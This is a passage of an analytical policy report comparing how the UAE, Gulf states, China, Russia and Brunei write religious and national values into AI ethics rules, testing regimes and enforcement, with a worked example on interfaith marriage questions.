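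In early December 2026 the Interior Ministry went further, banning AI-generated and AI-modified images of Sheikh Zayed, the country's late founder, in its guidelines for vehicle decorations during Eid Al Etihad, the national day celebrations. *Eid Al Etihad* (Ata, 2026) mentions no procedure for approving exceptions. Even a driver who used AI only to sharpen an old photograph would break the ban. The guidelines also ask motorists to choose images consistent with the country's customs, traditions and societal values, and to avoid placing Sheikh Zayed in an inappropriate context.

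The three announcements turn respect for national symbols and leaders into AI rules. None sets a comparable rule for religion, such as a ban on AI images of prophets, although such an image could lead to a higher fine.

### Does content law explain why the charter omits religion?

The UAE may have left religion out of the charter because the media law already protected it. The timing is consistent with this, since the media law had been in force for seven months when the charter came out, and the Cabinet had issued the detailed regulation only the month before. The charter's last principle also refers developers to local laws, which include the media standards.

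But the charter gives no reason for the omission, and this explanation has at least two problems. First, the charter includes a principle on data privacy even though the UAE has had a federal data protection law since 2021. Second, Saudi Arabia also punishes online attacks on religious values, yet its AI principles refer to cultural values.

The charter's audience may better explain why it refers to local laws instead of Islamic beliefs. The government wants the UAE to be a leading nation in AI by 2031, and its web page on the charter lists more investment and a better position in global rankings among the expected results. A clause on Islamic beliefs could have worried foreign companies and engineers. A reference to local laws would worry them less because every country expects people to obey its laws. This explanation is also a guess about motives, but it fits the rest of the charter better,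 including the principle on technological excellence.

The omission matters less for the government because officials can act against a blasphemous AI video under the media law, without needing the charter.

However, the charter and the media law protect religions from insult more firmly than they protect believers from biased software, because the media law only covers what people publish and nobody can impose a fine under the charter. If a recruitment tool ranked Muslims above equally qualified Hindus, the media standards would not apply, since the tool would publish nothing. The charter's principle on algorithmic bias would apply, as it calls for systems that respect individual differences and work "without exclusion or discrimination". But to enforce a claim, a rejected applicant would have to rely on labour law, which bans religious discrimination by employers.

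### Qatar and the Gulf guide

Other Gulf governments have been more willing to mention local values in guidance on AI. Like the UAE in its charter, they have mostly relied on soft law. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens analysed the national AI strategies and related policies that the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) published between 2018 and 2024. They describe the common approach as "soft regulation" that emphasises national strategies and ethical principles.

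Qatar's communications ministry has issued ethical guidelines for people who use AI. According to a summary by GCC LexAI, a website on AI rules in the Gulf, the guidelines promote responsible practices "aligned with local values" and call for AI use that "respects cultural norms". They apply to private companies, government bodies, students and the general public. The summary refers developers to a companion document on ethical development and deployment.

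Qatar's wording does not mention God or Islam, so it is closer to Saudi Arabia's "cultural values" than to the UAE's media standards. It has no penalty, and would be difficult to enforce even if it did, because people disagree about what violates cultural norms. If a student in Doha asked a chatbot to explain evolution for a biology essay, some people might think the request violated those norms and others might not. The UAE's media standards are also vague, but they name what people must respect, and a committee judges each case.

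The GCC's guide is the most explicitly religious of these AI texts. At a meeting Oman chaired in Muscat in November 2023, the GCC's ministerial committee for e-government reviewed a guideline on the ethics of using AI (Oman Observer, *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics*). The committee later issued the *Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use*. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority says the manual reflects "shared Gulf values" and is meant to ensure that the use of AI "respects human dignity, Islamic principles, and GCC national identity" (*Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual*, 2025).

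The manual's core principles, as the agency lists them, are less distinctive:

- preserving human autonomy
- making systems safe and reliable
- promoting justice and non-discrimination
- protecting privacy and data security

A company could follow all four without knowing anything about Islam, and the same is true of the tasks in Saudi Arabia's risk framework. The phrase "GCC national identity" is also odd, because the GCC is a group of six states that each promote their own identity. A chatbot that treated Emirati and Omani customs as the same could annoy users in both countries.

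The UAE belongs to the GCC, which put Islamic principles into AI ethics, so it is less likely that Emirati officials object to the idea in general. They may have preferred to leave religion out of a charter that foreign investors would read.

The attorneys general of the GCC states approved a separate AI ethics document for public prosecutors at another meeting in Muscat. The document is meant to make prosecutors' work faster, more accurate and fairer, according to Zawya's *GCC attorneys general approve use of artificial intelligence ethics document*.

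### How Bahrain uses the guide

A GCC manual does not bind companies by itself, so its effect depends on what each member state does with it. Bahrain adopted it in July 2025, together with a national policy on the use of AI. The policy is mainly for decision-makers, legislators and officials who develop or run digital services. It stresses compliance with the manual and with national rules such as the Personal Data Protection Law.

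This probably gives the manual more weight inside government than outside it. A manager in a Bahraini ministry could tell staff to follow the manual and could write it into a supplier's contract, as with the Saudi checklist. The supplier would have good reason to ask what "Islamic principles" meant before signing. For a private company with no government customers, the manual is only advice. In its announcement, the agency mentioned no penalties for ignoring either document, though breaking the data protection law would have its own consequences.

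Bahrain may eventually have stricter rules. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy* reports that the Shura Council, the appointed upper house of parliament, had unanimously approved a 38-article AI bill whose main purpose was to prevent the illegal use of AI and AI-generated content. The council's approval does not make a bill law, because the elected lower house and the king also have a role. A ban on illegal AI content would depend on what other Bahraini laws prohibit, so religious values could enter through those laws even if the bill did not mention them.

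## How do China, Russia and Brunei write state values into AI rules?

China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass tests on this before they can lawfully launch one. Under Russia's AI law, signed in July 2026, models must respect "traditional spiritual and moral values" if their developers want a special status that brings state support. In early December the test for those values was still a draft. Brunei's voluntary AI guide mentions the state philosophy, Malay Islamic Monarchy, in one sentence of its introduction, but none of its seven principles puts that sentence into practice.

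### China: the duty

The Chinese Communist Party has promoted twelve core socialist values since its 2012 congress. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society, while patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for individuals. The values have been in the constitution since 2018. None of them concerns religion, although the state recognises five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism.

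It would be hard to check whether a chatbot upholds friendliness. Chinese regulators mostly avoid this problem by listing what a chatbot must not produce.

The list is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses a model only for its own research.

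Article 4 requires providers and users of such services to uphold core socialist values. It bans content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information. It also requires measures against discrimination, including discrimination based on belief.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible for AI output as its producer, a point older content laws leave open. If a banned answer appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, remove it, correct the problem (for example by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. An April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain, but the final text sets no deadline.

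### China: assessment and filing

Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company developing one goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data and its model's answers against the national standard, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
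3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself.
4. The CAC in Beijing makes the final decision and adds successful services to a public list.

The company also files its algorithm in a separate national registry. An app that connects to a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing.

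A company can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public until officials accept its filing, so filing is much like applying for a licence rather than just notifying the government.

### China: the numbers in the standard

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced a technical document from February 2024 and kept that document's main figures. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

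For a developer, "core socialist values" means eight kinds of banned content, and a chatbot can pass without promoting values such as dedication or prosperity.

Screening starts with the training data. If more than 5 percent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company should not use that source. People then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The company also runs automated checks on at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of the checked items must pass.

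After training, the company tests the model's answers with three banks of questions:

| Test | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

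Without the last test, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything political. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, customs, ethnic groups and history. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning Islam would risk failing.

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 questions and still pass. But Article 4 has no such allowance, so a provider could still be penalized for a banned answer after launch. Companies should also update their questions at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a fixed set.

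The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so a company could in theory show that its model is safe in another way. But officials use the standard when they review filings, and a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval.

### China: what happens to a service that fails

A company whose model misses a pass mark can retrain it, add filters and test it again. Until the filing succeeds, the company can't lawfully offer the service to the public.

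If the company launches anyway, or its chatbot later produces banned content, Article 21 of the measures applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop banned content. For services based abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking.

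### Russia: values as a condition for state support

Article 13 of Russia's constitution forbids any compulsory state ideology. But in November 2022, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree listing 17 traditional values that state policy should protect. The decree credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Judaism with helping to shape these values, and gives Orthodox Christianity a special role.

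The same 17 values appeared in the first draft of the AI law, in March 2026. They include patriotism, a strong family, collectivism, historical memory and "the priority of the spiritual over the material", according to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*. Human rights and freedoms are also on the list. The draft would have required developers of "sovereign" models to fine-tune them to reinforce traditional values.

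The digital ministry opened a consultation on the bill on 18 March, and the bill reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026)). By then the drafters had narrowed it to large foundation models, which other software can build on. They had also dropped a category of "trusted" models for government and critical infrastructure (Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026)).

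Large companies and business associations criticised the first version, but the provision on values remained. The Duma held all three readings on 7 and 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). Putin signed the law on 26 July, the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

The law lists "consideration and respect" for traditional values among its general principles, along with technological independence, human rights and respect for free will. By itself, this principle requires little of developers. The practical consequences come from a separate condition that a model must comply with these values to qualify for "sovereign" or "national" status.

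#### Which models the law covers

According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), a large foundation model must have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), perform many kinds of intellectual task at a human level or better, and serve as a basis for other software. The paper's examples include Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat, as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

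Only Russian companies can get the special status. A sovereign model must be entirely the work of a Russian developer, while a national model may include foreign components under an open licence. Both must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. According to Meduza, an IT industry source told the news outlet RBC that the model from the state bank Sberbank would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

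The law doesn't ban foreign models or require them to pass a values test. This is a little odd, since Putin has argued that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests them to its users. Yandex has to submit its model if it wants the status, but DeepSeek can give users advice about marriage that no Russian examiner has to check.

The government can partly close this gap by listing cases in which only sovereign or national models may be used. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be longer. If it included schools, for example, a developer selling them tutoring software would need a model that had qualified as sovereign or national.

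#### The draft test

On 30 November 2026, the independent channel TV Rain reported on a draft Russian decree for checking whether AI models comply with traditional values (*Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям*, 2026). The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would carry out the checks, and the federal budget would pay for them.

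Developers would have to disclose their model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model through its programming interface. The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data. Other AI models could help mark the answers.

The rules have been taking shape since at least August, when Yandex took part in a meeting at the ministry on possible ways to check models, according to RIA Novosti's *"Яндекс" рассказал о подготовке концепции проверки ИИ на духовные ценности* (2026). Yandex has therefore had some chance to influence a test it will have to take.

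Writing the reference answers will probably be the hardest part. Suppose a user asks whether to leave an ageing mother in Kazan for a much better-paid job in Moscow. The listed values of a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material both favour staying, but the list also includes the user's freedom to choose. The examiners could accept any balanced answer or mark a model down for not recommending that the user stay. TV Rain's account doesn't give a pass mark or a rule for such conflicts.

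The test tasks would also be public and change no more than once a year. That is fairer to developers than a secret test, but a company could easily cheat by fine-tuning its model on the published tasks without changing its other answers. China's monthly updates reduce this problem.

#### Where the law stood in late 2026

The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. From 1 March 2027, the day the ministry wants the testing decree to take effect, the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Information systems built on models that existed or were in use on that date are exempt from any such restriction until 1 September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia. So in early December 2026 the values requirement was law, but no model could yet have passed the planned test.

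The procedure is voluntary, and a positive result gives access to state support, including public procurement, as BFM.ru reported in August in *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). A company that failed could still offer its chatbot to the public, subject to the general laws on content.

### Brunei: a state philosophy in the introduction

Malay Islamic Monarchy (*Melayu Islam Beraja*, or MIB) has been Brunei's state philosophy since independence in 1984. It combines Malay language and customs, Islam as the official religion and a guide for public life, and rule by the sultan. It is a compulsory school subject. About four-fifths of the population are Muslim, and most of the rest are Christian or Buddhist.

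The Authority for Info-communications Technology Industry (AITI), which regulates the sector, published its *Draft Guide on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* in July 2024. The draft calls for people to use technology "responsibly and ethically" but doesn't mention religion or Melayu Islam Beraja. The final *Guide on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam*, published in April 2025, adds to the same sentence "appropriate cultural and religious considerations" and alignment with "the principles of Melayu Islam Beraja (MIB) and Maqasid of Shariah".

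The *maqasid* are the purposes of Islamic law. Jurists traditionally list five: protecting religion, life, intellect, family line and property. Some would be easy to connect to AI, since protecting property could cover fraud and protecting life could cover medical errors. AITI doesn't make these connections or explain either term.

It isn't clear who asked for the addition. AITI received 17 responses to its consultation, according to its web page *AI Governance and Ethics*. The working group behind the guide included an Islamic university, an Islamic bank, Microsoft and Huawei. The religious affairs ministry is not among the listed members, though it may have commented separately.

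The addition did not change the seven principles, which are transparency, data protection, security, reliability, fairness, human centricity and accountability. They draw on a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The guide illustrates them with imaginary companies, and none of the examples involves religion. In one, a company's AI system recommends products to customers without human oversight, which the guide presents as normal. If the company were a supermarket and the system suggested pork to Muslim customers, a manager would find no advice on whether this was a problem under MIB.

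Officials have overstated the guide's link to national values. The Scoop's *AI will be central to next digital master plan* (2025) reports that one official, Hj Hairul, said the guide's principles emphasise "alignment with national values", alongside transparency and human oversight. Transparency is one of the seven principles, but alignment with national values appears only in the introduction.

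AITI published a second edition of its AI guidelines in April 2026. It adds the risks of generative AI and examples of how organisations in Brunei have applied the principles, according to The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026). The article mentions no new duty based on MIB. The first edition was voluntary, as the US-ASEAN Business Council noted in *Brunei Releases Voluntary AI Guidelines to Enhance Responsibility and Trust* (2025), and the government still describes the second as guidance.

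Brunei relies on laws that predate its AI guide to penalise misuse of AI. In August 2026 a legislator asked how the government would deal with deepfakes, false advertisements and unauthorised use of creative works. The minister replied that officials look at the act and the harm, not whether someone used AI, and listed laws on personal data, cybersecurity, fraud and copyright (Ministry of Transport and Infocommunications, *Answer for Oral Question PL178* (2026)).

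The list omits the Syariah Penal Code, probably because the question was about consumers and copyright. That code has been fully in force since 2019 and punishes insults to the Prophet, among other offences. By the minister's reasoning, it would also cover AI-generated images.

### What makes a stated value enforceable

A developer has reason to take an official value seriously if a rule names who must follow it, sets a test, assigns an authority to check compliance, and attaches a penalty. The table applies these four conditions to the AI rules of China, Russia and Brunei.

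| | China | Russia | Brunei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | Provider of a public generative AI service | Developer that wants sovereign or national status | Nobody in particular |
| Test | Data checks and question banks with pass marks | Test tasks and reference answers, in a draft decree | None |
| Authority | The CAC and its provincial offices | The Ivannikov Institute, in the draft | AITI advises but doesn't check |
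| Penalty | No launch, suspension or fines | No special status or related state support | None |

A government can punish people without a precise test for what breaks the law. Under the UAE's media law, a committee decides what counts as disrespect, so a company can't find out before launch whether its chatbot will comply. China's question banks give a company a much better idea of whether it will, although passing the test is no defence if the chatbot later produces something illegal.

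A test without a penalty, such as Saudi Arabia's ethics checklist, has less force. Indonesia's draft regulation and Malaysia's bill would both impose duties on companies, but neither sets a test for Pancasila or the Rukun Negara.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the company. Losing state support could be serious for Sberbank, which is state-owned and might want its model in government offices. A foreign developer can't get the status, so the Russian values test gives it no reason to change its model.

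## Do official values change what AI principles require?

Official values change the wording of a few AI principles but add almost no new duties. The main ethics texts of Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE contain 35 principles between them, and the UNESCO Recommendation covers 33 of these in some form. The other two, on intellectual property and technological excellence, have nothing to do with religion or national ideology. Developers will find no definite guidance in any of the four texts on how a chatbot should answer a hard question about religion.

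### The principles side by side

The table covers the nine values in Indonesia's 2023 circular, the seven principles in Malaysia's 2024 guidelines, the seven in Saudi Arabia's 2023 text and the twelve in the UAE's charter. "Shared" means UNESCO has much the same principle, "reworded" means the country has added something or changed the emphasis, and "new" means UNESCO has no matching value or principle. Some of the labels are debatable.

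| UNESCO | Indonesia | Malaysia | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and dignity | Reworded: humanity | Reworded: human benefit and happiness | Reworded: humanity | Reworded: human-machine ties; human commitment; peaceful coexistence with AI |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Reworded: inclusivity | Reworded: inclusiveness | – | – |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Shared: accessibility | Shared: fairness | Shared: fairness | Shared: algorithmic bias |
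| Safety and security | Shared: security | Shared: reliability, safety and control | Shared: reliability and safety | Shared: safety |
| Privacy and data protection | Shared: personal data protection | Shared: privacy and security | Shared: privacy and security | Shared: data privacy |
| Transparency and explainability | Shared: transparency | Shared: transparency | Shared: transparency and explainability | Shared: transparency |
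| Responsibility and accountability | Reworded: credibility and accountability | Shared: accountability | Shared: accountability and responsibility | Shared: governance and accountability |
| Human oversight | – | – | – | Reworded: human oversight |
| Sustainability | Shared: sustainable development and environment | – | Shared: social and environmental benefits | – |
| Awareness and literacy | – | – | – | Shared: AI awareness |
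| Compliance with international law | – | – | – | Reworded: treaties and applicable laws |
| No match | New: intellectual property | – | – | New: technological excellence |

A dash means the country has no separate principle for a subject, though it may cover the subject elsewhere. Saudi Arabia, for example, covers human control under its humanity principle.

Three of the rewordings bring in official values. UNESCO wants inclusiveness to be consistent with international law, while Malaysia wants it to comply with the federal constitution and the Rukun Negara. Saudi Arabia puts cultural values beside human rights. UNESCO's principle of human oversight is mainly meant to ensure that a person or company is always responsible for an AI system, and the UAE adds "ethical values and social standards" for the overseer to apply.

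Indonesia's rewordings of AI principles don't depend on Pancasila. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces the circular's text, in which the humanity principle covers human rights, social relationships, and people's beliefs and opinions. The credibility and accountability principle is more demanding for a chatbot, because it requires information from AI to be trustworthy when someone shares it with the public.

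The two new principles require little of developers. Indonesia's requires AI to follow intellectual property law, which already applies. The UAE's reflects the government's wish to lead in technology, so it is closer to an economic goal than a limit on what a company may do.

The Arab League Educational, Cultural and Scientific Organization (ALECSO), a regional body, went further in the AI ethics charter it adopted on 17 June 2025. *An analytical framework for an ethics of AI in Saudi Arabia* (Abulaban and Belabes, 2025) quotes a passage from the charter saying that anyone who develops, distributes or uses AI should respect Arab heritage and Islamic beliefs, and should not "violate, distort, or offend them". The duty covers generative AI and every stage of a system's life. This principle is new, because UNESCO protects believers from discrimination but has no rule against offending beliefs.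 An image generator that drew the Prophet on request would probably breach it. But ALECSO has no power to fine a company, and none of the four national texts contains an equivalent principle.

### What comparative studies have found

Published comparisons, which mostly cover one region at a time, also find little that is distinctively religious. Albous and colleagues coded the national AI strategies of the six Gulf states and counted ten principles, none of them religious. Privacy appeared in all six strategies, accountability and transparency in five each, and fairness in four. The coders agreed well beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

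They also scored how unusual each principle was, using the natural logarithm of 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of strategies that mention it. A principle in all six strategies scores 0, and a principle in only one scores about 1.79. The highest scores went to collaboration and inclusivity, which only Saudi Arabia mentioned, and benefit to humanity, which only Qatar mentioned. A strategy with a principle on Islamic values would have stood out by this measure.

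The count covers only named principles, so it misses some references to religion. Qatar's strategy, for instance, calls for a framework consistent with the country's "social, cultural, and religious norms". Albous and colleagues also suggest that the Islamic duty to conceal what is private (*satr al-'awrat*) could shape rules on data, and that Islamic norms of modesty could conflict with face recognition. A Gulf government could address that conflict by, for example, requiring that women who cover their faces have another way to prove their identity.

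Abulaban and Belabes, of King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, compare Saudi Arabia's AI principles with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union. They conclude that the Kingdom develops UNESCO's guidance by adding its own cultural and strategic considerations. The seven Saudi principles they list support this only modestly, since most closely match principles in the other lists. Their own proposal would change more, because it makes sharia the foundation, adds morality, law, ethics and technical matters, and starts from the family and society instead of the individual user.

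*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of policies and data protection laws, a global opinion poll and consultations with 23 stakeholders. It found that AI rules in the region were largely voluntary, with few enforceable safeguards. Work on inclusion focused mostly on whether data represented the population, and less on who builds AI or takes part in decisions.

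*Aligning AI with Islamic Values*, a review of 104 publications from 2016 to 2025 in the Scopus database, identifies a mismatch between universal ethical principles and their application in Muslim societies. It also describes the research so far as limited in scope. Adding more principles would not necessarily fix the mismatch.

### May a Muslim woman marry a non-Muslim man?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a Muslim woman may marry a non-Muslim man. Most Muslim jurists hold that she may not, although a Muslim man may marry a Christian or Jewish woman. Some modern scholars disagree. The legal answer depends on the country. Saudi law and Malaysia's state Islamic family laws forbid the marriage, and Indonesian law makes a marriage's validity depend on the couple's religions. The UAE's federal family law also forbids it, but Abu Dhabi has a civil marriage law that covers some foreigners.

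A developer could make the chatbot give only the majority ruling, describe the ruling along with the dissent and the local law, or decline to answer.

UNESCO's Recommendation supports the fuller answer. Under paragraph 20, nobody should restrict the scope of people's "lifestyle choices" or beliefs, and paragraph 13 affirms the equal worth of every person regardless of gender or religion. The preamble also cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives adults the right to marry "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion". A chatbot can still report the religious ruling accurately, but UNESCO leaves open whether it must add that the ruling conflicts with human rights or may wait until a user asks.

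**Indonesia.** The value of humanity protects the beliefs of users who accept the ruling and the opinions of those who reject it, so the chatbot must not mock either. Credibility requires the chatbot to get Indonesian law right. The circular also lists a responsibility, which InfoKomputer reproduces, to ensure that AI does not make policies or decisions "concerning humanity" (in Indonesian). On a natural reading, the chatbot should inform the couple and leave the decision to them. The developer still doesn't know whether to put the religious ruling or the dissenting view first, or whether to include the dissent at all.

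The draft regulation classifies AI systems that handle the same question by how they are used, but the classification does not determine what the answer should be. According to Mondaq's summary, a public chatbot that explains administrative requirements is low-risk, which would cover one that lists the documents a couple needs. If a registry used AI to decide whether to register the marriage, the system could be high-risk because of its effect on rights and public services.

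Malaysia's 2024 guidelines support two answers. The section on belief in God asks developers to include diverse religious perspectives, which favours mentioning the dissent. The page on Islam warns against crossing Islamic boundaries, which could favour giving the majority ruling alone. The constitution prevails over both, but it leaves Islamic family law to the states and doesn't regulate chatbots.

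The AI Governance Bill would add little for a chatbot that only describes a forbidden marriage, because describing one does not break the law against it. A chatbot that helped a couple in Johor arrange an illegal ceremony would be a harder case, because the bill lists breaking any written law as a harm.

Under Saudi Arabia's 2023 principles, a system's results should not conflict with the Kingdom's cultural values, which suggests giving the majority ruling. But the 2026 risk framework's version of the humanity principle includes "avoiding deception and keeping humans in control of choices", according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. Claiming that all scholars agree would be misleading, so a careful developer might mention the dissent briefly and state Saudi law clearly. SDAIA doesn't confirm or rule out that approach.

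If SDAIA adopted Abulaban and Belabes's proposal, the case for the majority ruling would be much stronger, because sharia would come first. Abulaban and Belabes also stress Article 10 of the Basic Law, under which the state works to maintain Arab and Islamic family values. The chatbot might then discuss the woman's parents and future children before her own preference.

The UAE charter's clearest instruction is to follow local law, so the chatbot should state the law correctly and perhaps ask about nationality and emirate. The charter does not require it to give a religious ruling. If a company published the answer, the media standards would forbid disrespect for Islamic beliefs, but a polite account of a disagreement among scholars is probably not disrespectful.

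Older UAE guidance is even less specific. *AI Ethics*, from the government's AI office (MOCAI), includes the principle "We will give AI systems human values". People on both sides of the marriage question could claim their answer reflects human values.

A short answer would probably be acceptable under all of these texts if it stated local law, attributed the religious ruling to the jurists who hold it, and insulted nobody. But the developer would have to work that out alone and couldn't be sure an official would agree.

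### What an instruction looks like

China's approach is more useful to a developer because it includes a test. The Chinese standard has a bank of questions that a model should answer. The marriage question would fit in that bank, so declining it would count against the chatbot.

The standard still doesn't specify the correct answer. Assessors might reject an answer that described women as less capable of choosing a husband, because discrimination is among the listed risks, but they could pass one that only reported the ruling.

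An Indonesian ministry could write a similar test without adopting China's values. It might collect 300 questions about interfaith marriage from users of different religions. A chatbot would pass if it stated Indonesian law correctly in at least 95 percent of its answers, attributed every religious ruling to a named body, and refused no more than 5 percent of the questions. Companies would then know what their chatbots had to do, even if they disputed the pass marks.

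An instruction can also be a procedure. The Chinese draft rules translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* require companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up or hire an ethics review committee. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the committee's job is to confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China issued a final trial version in April 2026. "Social order" is as vague as "cultural values", but the committee has to decide what it means before a project goes ahead.

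### Are the official values only decoration?

The main criticism of these texts is that governments put a national or religious label on an international list of principles. The order of events supports this in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, where the principles existed before officials connected them to the Rukun Negara or Islam. Albous and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing" in the Gulf, or high-minded principles without effective oversight.

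Some of the sharpest criticism comes from journals published by Indonesia's own Pancasila agency, BPIP. In *Pancasila and Technogeopolitics*, Permana and Prasetyo (2025) distinguish Pancasila as rhetoric, which justifies choices the government has already made, from Pancasila as a real guide to policy. Permana and Prasetyo, the second of whom works at BPIP, want the government to turn the five principles into measurable benchmarks.

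The researchers searched government documents for references to justice, sovereignty, inclusivity and collaboration, and matched these to Pancasila. Almost any policy document mentions justice or collaboration, so the same search would also match the OECD's AI principles to Pancasila.

In *Ethics of Using Artificial Intelligence Reviewed from Pancasila and Bhinneka Tunggal Ika*, Yuwono, Sebastian and colleagues (2026) call earlier work on Pancasila and technology "normative-declarative", meaning it lists principles without showing how to use them. They try to fix this by deriving an AI principle from each of Pancasila's five principles. Social justice, for example, leads to funding for AI in the public sector and small businesses, and democracy leads to citizens' meetings on AI.

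Yuwono and colleagues' most original reading is of belief in God, which they interpret as "transcendental responsibility". This includes cutting data centres' carbon emissions and rejecting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) if it would stand above humans. UNESCO already asks for lower emissions but sets no such limit on general intelligence. An Indonesian regulation with that limit would be a clear case of an official value changing what developers may do. The government's draft contains nothing similar, and Yuwono and colleagues don't propose a way to tell when a system stands above humans.

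The word "imported" is partly unfair because all four countries belong to UNESCO, whose members adopted the Recommendation together. Abulaban and Belabes also count Saudi Arabia among the states that helped develop it. The charge that official values are decoration is harder to answer, and defenders of these values have three main replies.

#### Legitimacy

People may accept AI rules more readily if the rules reflect their own beliefs. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes a similar case for Indonesia, presenting Islamic ethics as suited to a religious society and complementary to UNESCO, OECD and European norms. It uses the purposes of Islamic law to support action against digital identity theft, degrading content and breaches of privacy. A secular regulator would want the same measures, but a Muslim user might find the religious reasons more convincing.

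This is plausible, but the texts are poorly suited to the task. SDAIA's Islamic values received little press coverage, and Malaysia's guidelines leave the Rukun Negara out of the part for developers. Business advice is also largely generic. KPMG's *The future of AI governance* tells companies that adopting the UAE charter will align them with "societal values", but it recommends tasks such as tracking where data came from, auditing for bias and keeping humans in control.

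Public opinion offers only limited evidence on this question. In the 2021 poll that Roupakia and colleagues used, 33 percent of Southeast Asians expected AI to mostly help people in their country, compared with 39 percent worldwide. Malaysians and Indonesians were more worried than hopeful, so their governments have reason to seek public trust. Optimism was higher in countries with stronger AI governance and technical capacity, which suggests that competent oversight may matter more than a preface citing familiar values. But this is only a correlation, and the poll predates all four national texts.

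#### Later interpretation

Even if an official value adds no duty now, it could later help officials interpret an unclear rule. The strongest support for this reply comes from Malaysia's guidelines, which require the AI principles to align with the constitution and the Rukun Negara. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that Indonesian ministries have a responsibility to keep "recontextualizing" policies as society changes, guided by social justice and national unity. Saudi officials could similarly use the Basic Law to decide what "cultural values" means.

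The marriage example shows the limits of this. The Malaysian alignment rule could support either the majority ruling or a range of religious views, and an Indonesian official would find no obvious answer in national unity. Official values may widen an official's choices more than they guide them. They therefore have an effect, but not one that helps a developer plan ahead.

#### UNESCO's call for local context

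The texts support this reply best. UNESCO asks states to take local customs and religious traditions into account. On 16 March 2023, the philosophy faculty of Gadjah Mada University held a webinar with UNESCO on placing the Recommendation within Pancasila (Fakultas Filsafat UGM 2023). A university vice-rector hoped the research would become part of daily life and not remain a recommendation. Riyadh Daily likewise presents SDAIA's charter for the Islamic world and its work with UNESCO as parts of the same effort.

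UNESCO invited governments to cite their own values, but under paragraph 82, research on local ethical frameworks should also explore "technologically feasible solutions in line with these frameworks". A tested set of answers about interfaith marriage would be one such solution. A preamble that mentions Pancasila, or a checklist question about whether a system respects cultural values, leaves developers to work out such solutions themselves.

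## Who interprets the official values, and what happens to people who do not share them?

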